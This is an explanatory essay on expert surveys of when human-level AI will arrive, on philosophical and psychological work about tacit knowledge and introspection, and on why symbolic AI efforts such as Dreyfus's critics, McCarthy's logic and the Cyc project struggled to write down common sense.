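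Over the whole period from 2016 to 2023, the wait that researchers predicted in these surveys shrank by 21 years, while only seven years passed. The predicted date therefore moved 14 years earlier.

AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 and published the results 21 months later, in September 2026. The title, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*, suggests that the predicted date moved closer again.

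### How three answers become one date

The "median HLMI year" in these surveys is the year in which the respondents' combined forecast reaches 50 percent, not the median respondent's answer. Each respondent gives three points, such as a 10 percent chance by 2030, a 50 percent chance by 2045 and a 90 percent chance by 2090. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that analysts fit a smooth curve to each person's points and then combine the curves. AI Impacts combines them by averaging the probabilities for each year.

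Both steps require judgement, and the second can greatly affect the result when people disagree. In an extreme case, 51 percent of respondents might be certain that HLMI will arrive in 2035 and the other 49 percent certain that it will arrive in 2100. The average probability would then pass 50 percent in 2035. If 2 percent of the respondents switched from 2035 to 2100, the average would not pass 50 percent until 2100, and the combined date would move by 65 years. Real answers are spread out more evenly, so the combined date is less sensitive than this in practice. But individual researchers do disagree widely, as AI Impacts stresses, and part of a large shift in the combined date may come from a modest shift in opinion.

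The wide spread also means that the median alone can mislead. In 2023 the combined forecast gave a 10 percent chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 50 percent chance by 2047. A reader who remembers only "2047" could wrongly conclude that the researchers had ruled out an earlier date.

The way AI Impacts asks for the three points also affects the forecasts. In its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), some respondents receive probabilities and fill in the years, while others receive years and fill in the probabilities. People asked to name a year tend to give earlier forecasts than people asked how likely HLMI is within, say, twenty years. The two formats are logically equivalent, so AI Impacts uses both and combines the results.

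### Why "full automation of labour" comes so much later

The wording of the question has a far bigger effect. AI Impacts also asks about "full automation of labour", defined as the point when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that the combined forecast in 2023 gave a 50 percent chance of this by 2116, 69 years after the same survey's date for HLMI.

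This gap is very hard to defend as a considered view about technology. Occupations consist of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can presumably do every job. Full automation ought therefore to arrive at the same time as HLMI or slightly earlier. Both questions also include an instruction to consider what is feasible and ignore whether anybody would adopt it, which should rule out delays from regulators, trade unions or nervous customers.

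Nobody knows exactly why the answers differ, but the two sets of questions are not quite parallel. Before they reach the question about full automation, respondents estimate dates for particular occupations, such as truck driver and surgeon, and try to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. By then they have hard cases in mind, whereas the phrase "every task" in the HLMI question is abstract and easy to pass over. The HLMI question also includes an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption, which the other question lacks. Some respondents may also think about adoption anyway, because a phrase like "full automation of labour" brings to mind an economy in which nobody works.

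The same researchers can therefore seem to predict that AI will replace human work in 24 years or in 93, depending on which answer someone quotes. Neither number is a reliable measure of what the field believes. Changes between surveys are more informative because the wording stays the same, so any distortion may partly cancel out.

The two dates do not even always move together. The 2016 survey put full automation about 120 years away, in the late 2130s. By the 2022 survey, that date had moved more than 25 years later, to 2164, while the HLMI date had barely changed. Between 2022 and 2023, both dates moved earlier, HLMI by 13 years and full automation by 48. This drop is the only clear movement in the series, because it appears in the answers to both questions.

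### Whose distance is five years?

Earlier surveys do not show a steady distance either. The median estimate in Donald Michie's 1972 survey was 50 years. In the mid-2000s, a survey of 26 technologists listed by AI Impacts gave a date of 2085, about 80 years away. These surveys asked different people different questions, so they cannot show a trend. But if experts had always put AI the same distance away, the figures should not range from 24 to 80 years.

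Some smaller groups expected HLMI much sooner. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, looked at forecasts made around December 2024 by a group of mostly junior AI professionals. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030, about five years away, but a single survey cannot show whether they would also have said five years in 2019. Many of them also thought it could have terrible consequences, an outlook Epoch AI describes as fairly common among people who work on AI safety. They had chosen a field whose importance depends partly on AI arriving soon, so their median is a poor guide to what AI researchers in general thought.

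By 2026 the differences between groups were still large. The Forecasting Research Institute reported a median date of 2050 for AGI, by its own definition. That was 24 years away, the same distance AI Impacts' respondents gave for HLMI in 2023. But the two figures come from different people answering about different targets, so they don't prove that the date slipped by three years in three years, as in the joke.

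The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, predicts a much nearer date for a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly when an AI company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, gave this a 50 percent chance of happening before 2029. Three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reported in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now thought it would probably happen in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down. They thought so because they estimated that AI was already speeding up AI research far more than they had expected.

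This group published a scenario called *AI 2027* in 2025, then moved its date later, and has now moved it earlier again. The forecast is for automated research, not HLMI, and is one of the few in this literature that people can check soon. If no system can automate research by the end of 2027, that will count against the group's judgement, whereas the median date from AI Impacts' 2023 survey will still be twenty years away.

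## Why can people not say how they do what they do best?

According to Mitchell, forecasts like Papert's summer schedule for computer vision go wrong partly because people are largely unaware of how complicated their own thinking is. Philosophers and psychologists have studied this unawareness for their own reasons, and the philosophical debate began before the term "artificial intelligence" existed.

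### Knowing how and knowing that

The British philosopher Gilbert Ryle distinguished knowing *that* something is so, such as that Turin is in Italy, from knowing *how* to do something, such as swim or play the piano. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), he attacked what he called the "intellectualist legend", the view that knowing how consists of knowing facts. On that view, a good chess player plays well because she first consults truths about chess and then applies them.

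Ryle objected that consulting truths is itself something people do well or badly, since a player can recall a sound maxim at the wrong moment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* reconstructs his argument in several ways. One version goes like this:

1. Whenever a person does something, she uses her knowledge of how to do it.
2. Suppose that knowing how to do something is knowing some fact.
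3. To use a fact, she must first contemplate it.
4. Contemplating is also something she does, so she must know how to do that. This means knowing a further fact, which she must contemplate too, and so on.

A chess player would have to contemplate infinitely many facts before she could move a pawn. People do move pawns, so at least one of the assumptions is false. Ryle thought it was the second.

Other philosophers reject the third assumption. Carl Ginet pointed out that someone leaving a room uses her knowledge that turning the knob opens the door, but does so automatically, without stating that fact to herself in any form. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson argue that the first assumption holds only for intentional actions, and that a person can contemplate a fact without intending to. If any of them is right, the regress never starts, and knowing how could still be a kind of knowledge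 of facts.

Ryle also objected that knowing facts does not seem to be enough for knowing how to do something. Suppose a swimming instructor points to a swimmer and tells a beginner, "That is a way in which you could swim too." The beginner believes it, and it is true, but she may still drown. Defenders of the intellectualist view reply that she knows the fact but lacks the practical grasp of it that a swimmer has. Critics find this obscure. Carlotta Pavese tries to clarify it by comparing a practical grasp to a computer program, which breaks a task into operations the system can already carry out. On this account, the beginner has an instruction she cannot carry out.

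Pavese's comparison also limits what Ryle's regress can prove about machines. A computer's circuits carry out basic operations without looking up instructions for following instructions. Ryle had a good case that following rules must end in something other than consulting a rule, but this is also true of every computer that runs a written program. The regress therefore cannot show that a skill is impossible to write down as rules.

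### Polanyi's bicycle and Minsky's remark

Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-British chemist turned philosopher, introduced the term "tacit knowledge" for knowledge that people show in doing something but cannot fully put into words. He summarized the idea in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) as "we can know more than we can tell".

One of his examples was riding a bicycle. In *Personal Knowledge* (1958) he wrote that he had questioned physicists, engineers and bicycle manufacturers, and had concluded that the principle by which cyclists keep their balance was not generally known. A cyclist who starts to fall to the right turns the handlebars to the right. The bicycle then follows a curve, and the resulting centrifugal force pushes her upright again. For a lean of angle θ at speed v, the curve that balances her has the radius

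r = v² / (g tan θ),

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 5 metres per second, a lean of five degrees calls for a curve with a radius of about 29 metres. At twice the speed, the radius is four times as large.

Hardly any cyclist knows this formula, and it would not help a beginner, who would fall before she could measure the angle and work out the radius. Polanyi was able to write the rule down, but he concluded that it cannot replace the skill.

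Polanyi's other famous example was recognising a face. Most people can pick out a friend in a crowd but cannot say how they do it. He noted that the police could learn more from a witness by showing her pictures of noses, mouths and other features, so that she could put together a face she was unable to describe. How much people can tell therefore depends partly on how someone asks them. But the witness still could not say how she knew which nose was the right one.

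Polanyi thought people's inability to explain their skills had to do with attention. A pianist attends to the music and relies on her fingers, and if she starts attending to her fingers she may stumble. On this account, she is unaware of the details of her finger movements because she plays well.

Marvin Minsky reached a similar view by trying to program a machine to stack a child's blocks. "In general, we're least aware of what our minds do best," he wrote in *The Society of Mind* (1986). He suggested that people pay conscious attention mainly when their other mental systems start to fail, so they notice simple processes that work badly more than complex ones that work well. He therefore warned against trusting people's offhand judgements about which activities are simple. Hans Moravec, after whom Moravec's paradox is named, gave an evolutionary reason for the same pattern. Minsky's remark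 links tacit knowledge to failed AI timelines, because a forecaster who judges the difficulty of seeing by how hard it feels will think it is easy.

### Do people know why they chose something?

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) collected experimental evidence that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements. They argued that people usually explain their own behaviour by applying a theory about what would plausibly cause it.

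In one experiment, 52 shoppers judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. None of them mentioned the position of the stockings as a reason, and when interviewers asked about it directly, almost all of them denied that it had mattered.

In another study, 81 students learned pairs of words and later did tasks such as naming a detergent. The pair "ocean-moon" was supposed to make them think of the brand Tide. Across eight word pairs, the expected answers doubled in frequency from 10 to 20 percent. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never mentioned them when explaining their answers. They said instead that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that they liked the box.

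Nisbett and Wilson also retold a 1931 experiment by Norman Maier that comes closer to skilled thinking. Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie the ends together. When they were stuck, he casually set one cord swinging. They typically tied a weight to a cord and swung it like a pendulum within 45 seconds of this hint. Fewer than a third said the hint had helped, even under persistent questioning. Maier had first shown some people a different hint, a weight twirling on a cord, which he had found to be useless. All of them credited the twirling weight and denied that the swinging cord had played any part.

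People's explanations of their own judgements may come from common beliefs about what influences people, rather than from observing their own thinking. Nisbett and Bellows had women read a long job application in which five details varied, such as whether the applicant had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The readers judged the applicant on four qualities and said how each detail had influenced them. Other people, who had not seen the application, guessed how such details would influence a judgement. Their guesses correlated strongly with the readers' reports, between 0.77 and 0.99 (1 would be a perfect match). For intelligence, the readers' reports matched the real effects of the details very well, with a correlation of 0.94, but so did the outsiders' guesses. For the other three qualities, the readers' reports matched the real effects poorly, with correlations of −0.31, 0.14 and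 0.11.

Nisbett and Wilson admitted that they had picked situations where they expected people to be wrong, and that their studies could not show that people are never right about their own thinking. They were also no better than their participants at predicting what would influence a choice.

The stockings have since become a standard example of how such a result can mislead. Newell and Shanks, in *Unconscious influences on decision making* (2014), point out that the shoppers tended to look at the pairs one at a time from left to right. If a shopper prefers each new pair unless it seems worse than the one before, and all the pairs are identical, she will end up with the last one. Her reason is then quality, as she says, and position matters only because it determines the order in which she looks. Newell and Shanks compare her to someone who views apartments from Monday to Thursday and takes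 Thursday's. It would be odd to claim that the day of the week had unconsciously influenced the choice.

In some later studies, people explained their own behaviour better than observers could, so Nisbett and Wilson's general claim was too strong. This objection is weaker for Maier's cord experiment, where people credited a hint that did not help. It seems safe to say that people sometimes give confident, false accounts of how they reached an answer, but these experiments don't show how often this happens outside a laboratory.

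### Learning rules without being able to state them

Most of those experiments asked people what caused a single choice. In 1967, the psychologist Arthur Reber studied something more like a skill. He generated strings of letters from an artificial grammar, which works like a map of one-way streets, each marked with a letter. Any route from the entrance to an exit spells a permitted string. For example, a tiny grammar might have a street marked T, then a loop marked P that can be repeated or skipped, then a street marked S that leads out. It would permit TS, TPS and TPPPS, but not TSP. Reber's grammar had more branches and loops.

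Participants in this type of experiment memorise strings that follow certain rules, without being told that the rules exist. The experimenter then reveals that there are rules and asks them to sort new strings by whether they follow the rules. People typically get about 65 percent right, compared with 50 percent for guessing, although they usually cannot describe the rules and often say they are guessing. Reber concluded that they had learned the rules unconsciously, much as children learn their native language, and called this implicit learning.

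Critics doubted that the participants had learned the grammar at all. In *Synthetic grammar learning*, Perruchet and Pacteau (1990) tested whether people had merely noticed which pairs of letters occur together. They made ungrammatical strings by putting permitted pairs in the wrong places. People were very poor at spotting these, though still better than chance. Their conscious knowledge of the pairs seemed to be enough to explain their scores on a standard test. In the tiny grammar above, somebody who remembers seeing TP but never SP would reject TSP without knowing anything about loops.

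Reber replied that people who learn strings in one set of letters still do somewhat better than chance when the experimenter swaps in new letters, which knowledge of particular letter pairs cannot explain. But someone who remembers TPPPS may find VXXXM familiar because each has one letter three times in a row in the middle, so even this result does not require anyone to have learned the whole grammar.

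Shanks and St. John (1994) reviewed this and several other kinds of experiment in *Characteristics of dissociable human learning systems* and concluded that unconscious learning had "not been satisfactorily established" in any of them. They argued that when participants can't state the rules, it is often because they learned examples and fragments instead, so the experimenter is asking for rules they never knew or used.

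The other main complaint is that the tests of awareness are too weak. Much of the argument is about an experiment in which people search a cluttered screen for a target. Some of the layouts repeat, and people become faster at those, but afterwards they seem unable to tell the repeated layouts from new ones. *Underpowered samples, false negatives, and unconscious learning*, a 2016 review co-written by Shanks, pooled the awareness tests from 73 studies of this task. On average, people recognised the repeated layouts slightly better than chance. The effect was 0.31 standard deviations, so an experimenter would need more than 80 participants to have a four-in-five chance of detecting it. A small study would usually miss it, leading researchers to conclude that participants were unaware of the repeated layouts.

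Researchers have also argued that learning must be unconscious because the people who learn the most are not the ones who recognise the most. *Raising awareness about measurement error in research on unconscious mental processes* found that the measurements are too unreliable to support this argument, and that we should expect very low correlations between learning and recognition anyway. *Missing Evidence for Implicit Recognition*, a reanalysis of 20 of these studies, found no evidence that people's response times showed more recognition than their explicit answers did.

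Defenders of unconscious learning can argue that people who do well on an awareness test may be following a gut feeling. *Learning to suppress a distractor may not be unconscious* accepts that this is possible, but objects that the same test then can't prove a lack of awareness when people do badly on it. Newer studies often ask for confidence ratings as well. *Implicit learning of unfamiliar tone sandhi patterns in lexical recognition* describes one criterion, under which knowledge counts as unconscious if people beat chance on answers they call guesses.

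The dispute continues. Sher and Winkielman (2014) agree with Newell and Shanks that poor measures of awareness limit the evidence for unconscious influence, but think Newell and Shanks understate how much evidence there is. They also note that claiming unconscious influence means claiming that people can think in ways they are unable to report. The critics have seriously weakened the case for a clever unconscious mind that works out abstract rules, but they have not shown that people can explain their skills. Even a participant who recognises a familiar pair of letters usually can't write down the grammar, and programming a skill requires much more than recognition from the person who has it.

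### Collins's three kinds of tacit knowledge

Polanyi used one term for everything people know but do not tell. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), the sociologist Harry Collins sorted this knowledge by why people do not tell it.

**Relational** tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could put into words but have not. They may be keeping it secret, or they may not realise that the listener lacks it or that it matters. In the 1970s Collins studied laboratories trying to copy a new kind of gas laser. He found that none had succeeded using published papers alone, and that those that succeeded had been in contact with people who already had a working laser. One important detail was the length of certain electrical leads, which the papers did not explain.

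**Somatic** tacit knowledge, such as how to balance on a bicycle, goes unstated because of how human bodies and brains work. Collins imagined cycling on a small asteroid, where the bicycle would fall so slowly that the rider could follow written instructions for staying upright. On Earth, people are too slow to use Polanyi's formula, but a machine with a tilt sensor and a motor on the handlebars is fast enough. So this knowledge can also be written down, although cyclists cannot use the written version.

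**Collective** tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and people learn it by living in that society. Collins's example was riding a bicycle in traffic, which involves knowing when a driver's glance means "go ahead" and how far people in a particular city bend the rules. He saw no way to write this knowledge down completely, or to build a machine that had it, unless the machine could take part in social life as people do.

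Only the collective kind might plausibly be impossible to write down even in principle. Some of it is already written down, in highway codes for example, but the rest is hard to write down because customs change and how they apply depends on the situation. The difficulty has little to do with people being unaware of their reasons. A driver may be able to explain exactly why she waved a cyclist through, but there would still be no complete list of when she should. Balancing on a bicycle is different, because physicists can explain it even though cyclists can't.

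### Does "I cannot say how" mean "nobody can write the rules"?

Economists have used Polanyi's remark to explain why some jobs resisted automation, so it matters how much follows from it. To get from a person's silence about her skill to the impossibility of programming it, one needs several steps:

1. I can do this well, but I cannot report how I do it.
2. So nobody else can find out how I do it.
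3. So no set of rules describes what I do.
4. So no set of rules would enable a machine to do it.

English grammar is a good test, because fluent speakers follow its rules expertly but can rarely state them. Most people have never noticed that the plural ending is pronounced differently in "cats", "dogs" and "horses". After a hissing or buzzing sound such as *s*, *z*, *sh* or *ch*, speakers add an extra syllable, "iz". After other consonants made without vibrating the vocal cords, such as *p*, *t* and *k*, they add "s". After everything else they add "z". Children can follow these rules with words they have never heard. In 1958 the psychologist Jean Berko showed young children a drawing of an invented creature called a "wug", and when they saw two, most said "wugs", with a *z*.

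The second step fails because a phonetics student can learn this rule in a minute and turn it into a few lines of a program. Linguists discovered such rules by collecting examples of what people say and what sounds wrong to them, proposing a rule and looking for exceptions, rather than by asking speakers to explain themselves. Speakers can supply this evidence without any insight into their own minds.

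Researchers have partly explained harder cases too. Many English speakers accept "Who do you wanna meet?" but find "Who do you wanna win?" odd, and few could say why. Linguists noticed that the second question corresponds to "you want *who* to win", with "who" between "want" and "to". They proposed that people do not run two words together across the gap left when "who" moves to the front of the question, though they still argue about the details. *The Cambridge Grammar of the English Language* (2002) takes more than 1,800 pages to describe the language. Since the early 1990s, researchers have been writing the English Resource Grammar, a set of explicit rules that a computer can use to analyse most sentences in ordinary edited text.

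None of these grammars is complete. The linguist Edward Sapir wrote in 1921 that "all grammars leak", and nobody has written a complete one since. English still shows that the third step is invalid, because a rule can accurately describe a skill even when the people who have that skill cannot state the rule. But because the grammars are incomplete, English does not prove that every skill can be formalised.

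The artificial-grammar experiments raise the possibility that a rule describing what people do may not be the one in their heads, if they have any rule there at all. Speakers might form some plurals by analogy with words they remember. The difference would matter to a psychologist, but anybody could still program the plural rule. A machine does not have to work as a person does, which is also why the fourth step fails. Deep Blue, for example, beat Kasparov without choosing its moves as a human player would.

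If people are unaware of the rules behind their skills, it follows only that those rules will be hard to find. Skilled people cannot tell a programmer how they do what they do, and if Nisbett and Wilson are even partly right, some will give plausible rules that they do not follow. Hubert Dreyfus had other grounds for believing that skilled behaviour cannot be reduced to rules, and those need a separate answer.

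People who are unaware of how they do something can also easily overlook how much work it involves. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets. People lowered their ratings after trying to write a step-by-step explanation of how each device worked. The study tested understanding of devices, so it is only indirect evidence about skills such as seeing or walking, but the error is probably larger for abilities that nobody ever has to explain. An early AI researcher who had never tried to write down how she recognised a cup had little reason to suspect that programming a computer to do it would take more than a summer. The fact that she underestimated the work is not evidence that it was impossible.

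## Why did writing the rules down fail?

Researchers in symbolic AI tried to write down everyday competence. In *Scripts, Plans and Knowledge*, Schank and Abelson (1975) proposed that a program could understand routine events using scripts, which describe what normally happens in a familiar situation. In the restaurant script, as described in TECFA's *Script theory (R. Schank)*, a customer enters and sits down, orders, eats, then pays and leaves. Each scene consists of basic actions such as PTRANS (moving something to another place) and ATRANS (giving something to someone).

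A script lets a program fill in what a storyteller leaves out. Suppose Anna orders soup in a story, leaves a tip and goes home, with no mention of eating. A program with the restaurant script can infer that she ate the soup. Schank and Abelson described a program called SAM that used scripts in this way.

### Writing a rule for paying the bill

The trouble starts when somebody tries to make the script accurate. Here are some rules for the payment step alone:

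1. A customer who has eaten pays before she leaves.
2. Rule 1 does not apply if she paid when she ordered, as at a burger counter.
3. Rule 1 does not apply if somebody else is paying.
4. Rule 1 does not apply if the restaurant cancels the bill because the food was bad.

Very little of the knowledge a program needs to apply the third and fourth rules is about restaurants. For the third rule, it has to work out who is paying, which may depend on whose birthday it is, who invited whom, and whether the lunch is for business. For the fourth, it needs a definition of bad food. A hair in the soup counts, but a curry that is too hot for Anna probably doesn't if the menu warned her. If she ate the whole meal before complaining, she usually has to pay, unless it made her ill.

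The program also has to decide whether the script applies. A woman who walks into a restaurant with a toolbox may have come to fix the dishwasher or to eat lunch.

Exceptions to a rule often have exceptions of their own. In *Lecture by Professor Hubert Dreyfus Presented at UH 1/27/98*, Dreyfus (1998) discussed a rule about presents, roughly that people do not want another of something they already have. The rule is false for dollar bills, marbles and cookies, but a child can have too many marbles, and one giant cookie is enough for most people. According to Dreyfus, Marvin Minsky once thought a program would need about 100,000 facts for common sense, but a generation later considered AI the hardest problem science had ever taken on.

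Objects are no easier to define than events. The University of Houston's *Dreyfus Class Presentation 1/26/98* (1998) uses the example of a chair. A definition that requires legs and a back excludes beanbag chairs, while one that covers anything people sit on includes bicycle seats. In *The Current Relevance of Merleau-Ponty's Phenomenology of Embodiment* (1996), Dreyfus argued that a chair invites sitting only for creatures whose knees bend the right way, who have learned to sit, and who grew up in a culture with chairs. A programmer who wanted a complete definition would have to include much about human bodies and customs.

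### Dreyfus on relevance

Dreyfus had been making this kind of argument since the 1960s. Brey (2001) recounts that the research organisation RAND recruited Dreyfus through his brother Stuart to evaluate Newell and Simon's AI work. Dreyfus concluded that they were on the wrong track.

Dreyfus (1965), in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, gave the example of a machine that bets on horse races. He allowed that it might do better than the average handicapper using only the horse's age, jockey and past performance. But other facts occasionally decide a race, such as the horse being allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey having just had a fight with the owner. Nobody can list all such facts in advance. A machine that checked every possibly relevant fact would never finish, and one that kept to a fixed list would sometimes miss what mattered. Dreyfus thought people avoid this choice because they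 keep these possibilities on the "fringes of consciousness" and notice one when it becomes important. He later wrote, in *What Computers Still Can't Do*, that people have what they need distributed around them and not "carefully indexed in a filing cabinet".

An obvious remedy is to write more rules, which tell the program which facts to consider. Dreyfus replied with a regress like the one Ryle had used against the intellectualist legend:

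1. A real-life problem comes with no limit on the facts that might matter, so a program cannot try them all.
2. It therefore needs a planning program to pick out the facts and operations that are essential.
3. The planning program must also tell the essential from the inessential, so it needs a planning program of its own.
4. This continues until a human programmer steps in and makes the distinction.

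The regress is a good argument against a program that gets its sense of relevance only from further rules, but it does not rule out a machine that gets it some other way. Human brains stop the regress somehow, and Dreyfus did not show that only brains could.

Dreyfus also thought the definitions would be circular. To evaluate a chess position, a program needs a definition of "danger". Whether a piece is in danger depends on things like the possibility of a forced mate, and a precise definition of those would have to mention whether pieces are in danger. A human player makes the idea only as precise as the move requires. He expected a program would have to use crude definitions or get stuck in a loop.

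From these arguments he derived a forecast of what programmers could and could not achieve:

| Kind of activity | Some of Dreyfus's examples | Could a digital computer do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Association, where context is irrelevant | word-by-word translation, simple memory games | yes |
| Simple formal | tic-tac-toe, reading a typed page | yes |
| Complex formal | chess, Go | only to a small extent |
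| Non-formal | riddles, translating a natural language, recognising varied and distorted patterns | no |

Dreyfus expanded the report into a book, *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), which credited Descartes with an early version of the argument. Descartes thought that a machine would need a separate arrangement of parts for each action, and that nobody could build enough of these arrangements to cover every situation in life. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books took Dreyfus to be claiming that machine intelligence was impossible on general philosophical grounds, except perhaps for some very narrow problems.

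### What AI researchers replied

Newell and Simon criticised the report vigorously, according to Brey. In the longest surviving reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), Seymour Papert complained that Dreyfus treated the failure of one algorithm as proof that no algorithm could work. For example, Dreyfus had worried about how long a computer would take to search a long list, as if it had to check the items one at a time. A program that keeps a million items in order can find any of them in about 20 steps by repeatedly halving the part it still has to search.

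Papert also objected that Dreyfus ignored the size of computers. A computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity might manage a task that was beyond the machines of the 1960s. He turned out to be right about chess. Deep Blue's programmers could rely on crude definitions of danger because the machine searched an enormous number of positions.

Papert also thought Dreyfus compared real machines with imaginary people. People do not have an infinite number of facts in their heads, and many gamblers have lost money on horses with allergies. Papert did not accept introspection as evidence either, pointing out that when he looked at a clear blue sky, he saw no sign of the separate cells in his retina. If people are as unaware of their own thinking as Minsky and Mitchell believe, the feeling of having facts on the fringes of consciousness is weak evidence of how the brain finds the relevant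 one.

The two also argued about how well programs could play chess. Dreyfus reported that a ten-year-old novice had beaten Newell, Shaw and Simon's program in 1960, and wrote in 1965 that no program could play even amateur chess. Papert replied that the 1960 program had not been fully debugged, and that a newer one had since beaten Dreyfus.

Papert was less convincing when he denied that AI was stagnating. He had proposed the summer vision project only eighteen months earlier. Computer vision and translation remained very difficult for decades, as Dreyfus had expected.

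Muehlhauser read Dreyfus's 1965 report expecting to find it weak, but concluded that its criticisms of 1960s methods were largely correct, for roughly the right reasons. He also found that AI researchers hardly answered it, and often misrepresented it when they did. Papert's reply was a draft marked "not for distribution". But Muehlhauser faulted Dreyfus for careless wording. Dreyfus often wrote that something was impossible for a "digital computer" when he meant one programmed with the symbolic methods of the time.

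Armstrong and colleagues are less willing to excuse Dreyfus's wording. They call the report's predictions astoundingly prescient for 1965, but think he took them too far when he suggested that computers might be near their limit and advised researchers to think about "non-digital automata". By 2014 digital computers could beat everyone at chess and translate most passages understandably. They also think readers in 1965 could reasonably have doubted Dreyfus, because he was an outsider contradicting the experts. The narrow version of his claim has held up much better than the broad one, so critics who cite his success should say which version they mean.

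### The rowing boat

John McCarthy, who was as committed to symbolic AI as anyone, ran into similar difficulties when he tried to express common sense in logic. *Missionaries and Cannibals* (McCarthy, 1980) uses an old puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a rowing boat that seats two. The cannibals will eat the missionaries if they ever outnumber them on either bank.

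A programmer can describe any stage of the puzzle with three numbers, which count the missionaries, cannibals and boats on the starting bank. The puzzle begins at 331 and ends at 000, and one solution takes eleven crossings, starting 331, 220, 321, 300. A computer can easily find this solution, and Newell, Shaw and Simon's General Problem Solver had already solved the puzzle by about 1959. McCarthy wanted to know how a program could turn the English description into those numbers without a person's help.

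One obstacle is the frame problem, the problem of representing what an action does not change without writing a separate statement for everything it leaves alone. In a puzzle about missionaries crossing a river, for example, a programmer may have to specify that rowing across leaves the number of missionaries unchanged. With 100 facts and 50 possible actions, a programmer might need nearly 5,000 statements, most of them about facts that an action does not change. Philosophers later used the same name for the broader problem of how a thinker decides what is relevant.

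McCarthy illustrated the other obstacle with a story about an inventive dunce. Asked to solve the puzzle, the dunce suggests walking to a bridge. When you object that the puzzle has no bridge, he answers that nobody said there wasn't one. You rule out bridges, and he proposes a helicopter. When you show him the solution, he complains that the boat might leak or have no oars, and then that a sea monster might swallow it.

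The qualification problem is that nobody can list every condition an action needs to succeed, because someone can always add another. To cross a river in a rowing boat, for example, you need oars and rowlocks that are unbroken and fit each other.

McCarthy proposed a remedy called circumscription. The program assumes that nothing prevents the boat from being used unless its facts imply that something does. If someone then adds the fact that the boat leaks, the program withdraws its conclusion that the boat can cross. In ordinary logic, by contrast, a new fact never cancels a valid conclusion.

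McCarthy considered using probabilities instead, so that a program would treat a sea monster as very unlikely. He objected that people normally do not think of sea monsters at all, so they do not assign them a probability.

Logicians have since found workable ways to handle the narrow frame problem, which proved easier to overcome than the amount of knowledge a program needs. These methods can save a programmer from writing thousands of statements about what stays the same, but she still has to state what each action changes and what might go wrong.

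### Where rules worked

Rules did very well in domains where people could list everything that mattered. Newell, Shaw and Simon's Logic Theorist proved 38 of the 52 theorems they chose from *Principia Mathematica*. As Dreyfus acknowledged, a program by Hao Wang then proved all 52 in less than five minutes, without rules of thumb.

The expert system R1, which saved the Digital Equipment Corporation an estimated $40 million a year, had a similar advantage. It configured computer orders from the company's parts catalogue. Engineers knew how the parts fitted together and could check whether a configuration worked. Everyday events outside the order did not affect which parts the computer needed. Digital had 40 expert systems in use by 1988. DuPont's 100 systems saved an estimated $10 million a year, an average of $100,000 each, which suggests that many were modest programs for small jobs.

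To find the rules, a knowledge engineer would interview an expert, write down the rules she described, run the program on some cases and ask her what had gone wrong. Nisbett and Wilson's work suggests that an expert might sincerely describe rules she did not follow. The engineer might then discover the mistake only when the program failed on a case she found easy.

Rules also interfered with each other. Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, described how builders of expert systems gave each rule a largely invented certainty value, such as 0.99982, and then adjusted the fourth or fifth decimal place so that one rule would slightly outweigh another. One careful person might keep a small system consistent this way, but Lenat thought the method became unmanageable once dozens of people were making up numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules.

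### Cyc

Douglas Lenat led the most ambitious attempt to write down common sense. He began the Cyc project in 1984, and he described it as an expert system whose domain was all everyday objects and actions. Its developers entered statements so obvious that no encyclopedia would print them:

- Nobody eats while asleep.
- Other people's noses are normally visible, while their hearts are hidden.
- Half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table.

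Lenat wrote these by hand because he thought a program needs common sense before it can learn much from reading. In "the box is in the pen", the pen is probably an enclosure, while in "the pen is in the box" it is probably a writing pen. A reader who knows the usual sizes of pens and boxes can tell immediately. Lenat believed that about a million handwritten statements would be enough to get a program started, and that from the mid-1990s it could gather more knowledge by reading and learning.

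By 1995 his team had spent a person-century on the project and entered about a million statements using roughly 100,000 concepts. That was about 40 statements per person per working day, and the total was ten times the number of facts Minsky had once thought sufficient.

The developers ran into exceptions too. You can see a heart during surgery, and you can't see a nose in the dark. So they treated each statement as true by default and attached it to the contexts in which it held. They wrote hundreds of contexts, for situations such as weddings, camping trips and supermarket shopping. They also recorded that one statement was less likely than another, instead of inventing certainty numbers. This was a sensible response to the qualification problem and the clash of rules, but people had to write the contexts as well, and the program still had to determine which context it was in.

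Lenat admitted that he began with "little chance of success", but by 1995 he was much more hopeful. More than twenty years after the project began, the expected takeoff had still not happened. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reported that the company selling the commercial version was still interviewing experts and reading documents for each new customer. The system did have some success, such as flagging a possible case of insider dealing after it inferred that two people knew each other from an organisational chart showing that they had once sat next to each other.

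In *Cyc*, a critical history of the project, Liu puts the total at 30 million rules, $200 million and 2,000 person-years over 40 years, and finds no evidence of general intelligence. Evidence is lacking partly because the company was secretive and did not test Cyc on public benchmarks. But if Cyc had begun to educate itself, the company would have had every reason to publicise it.

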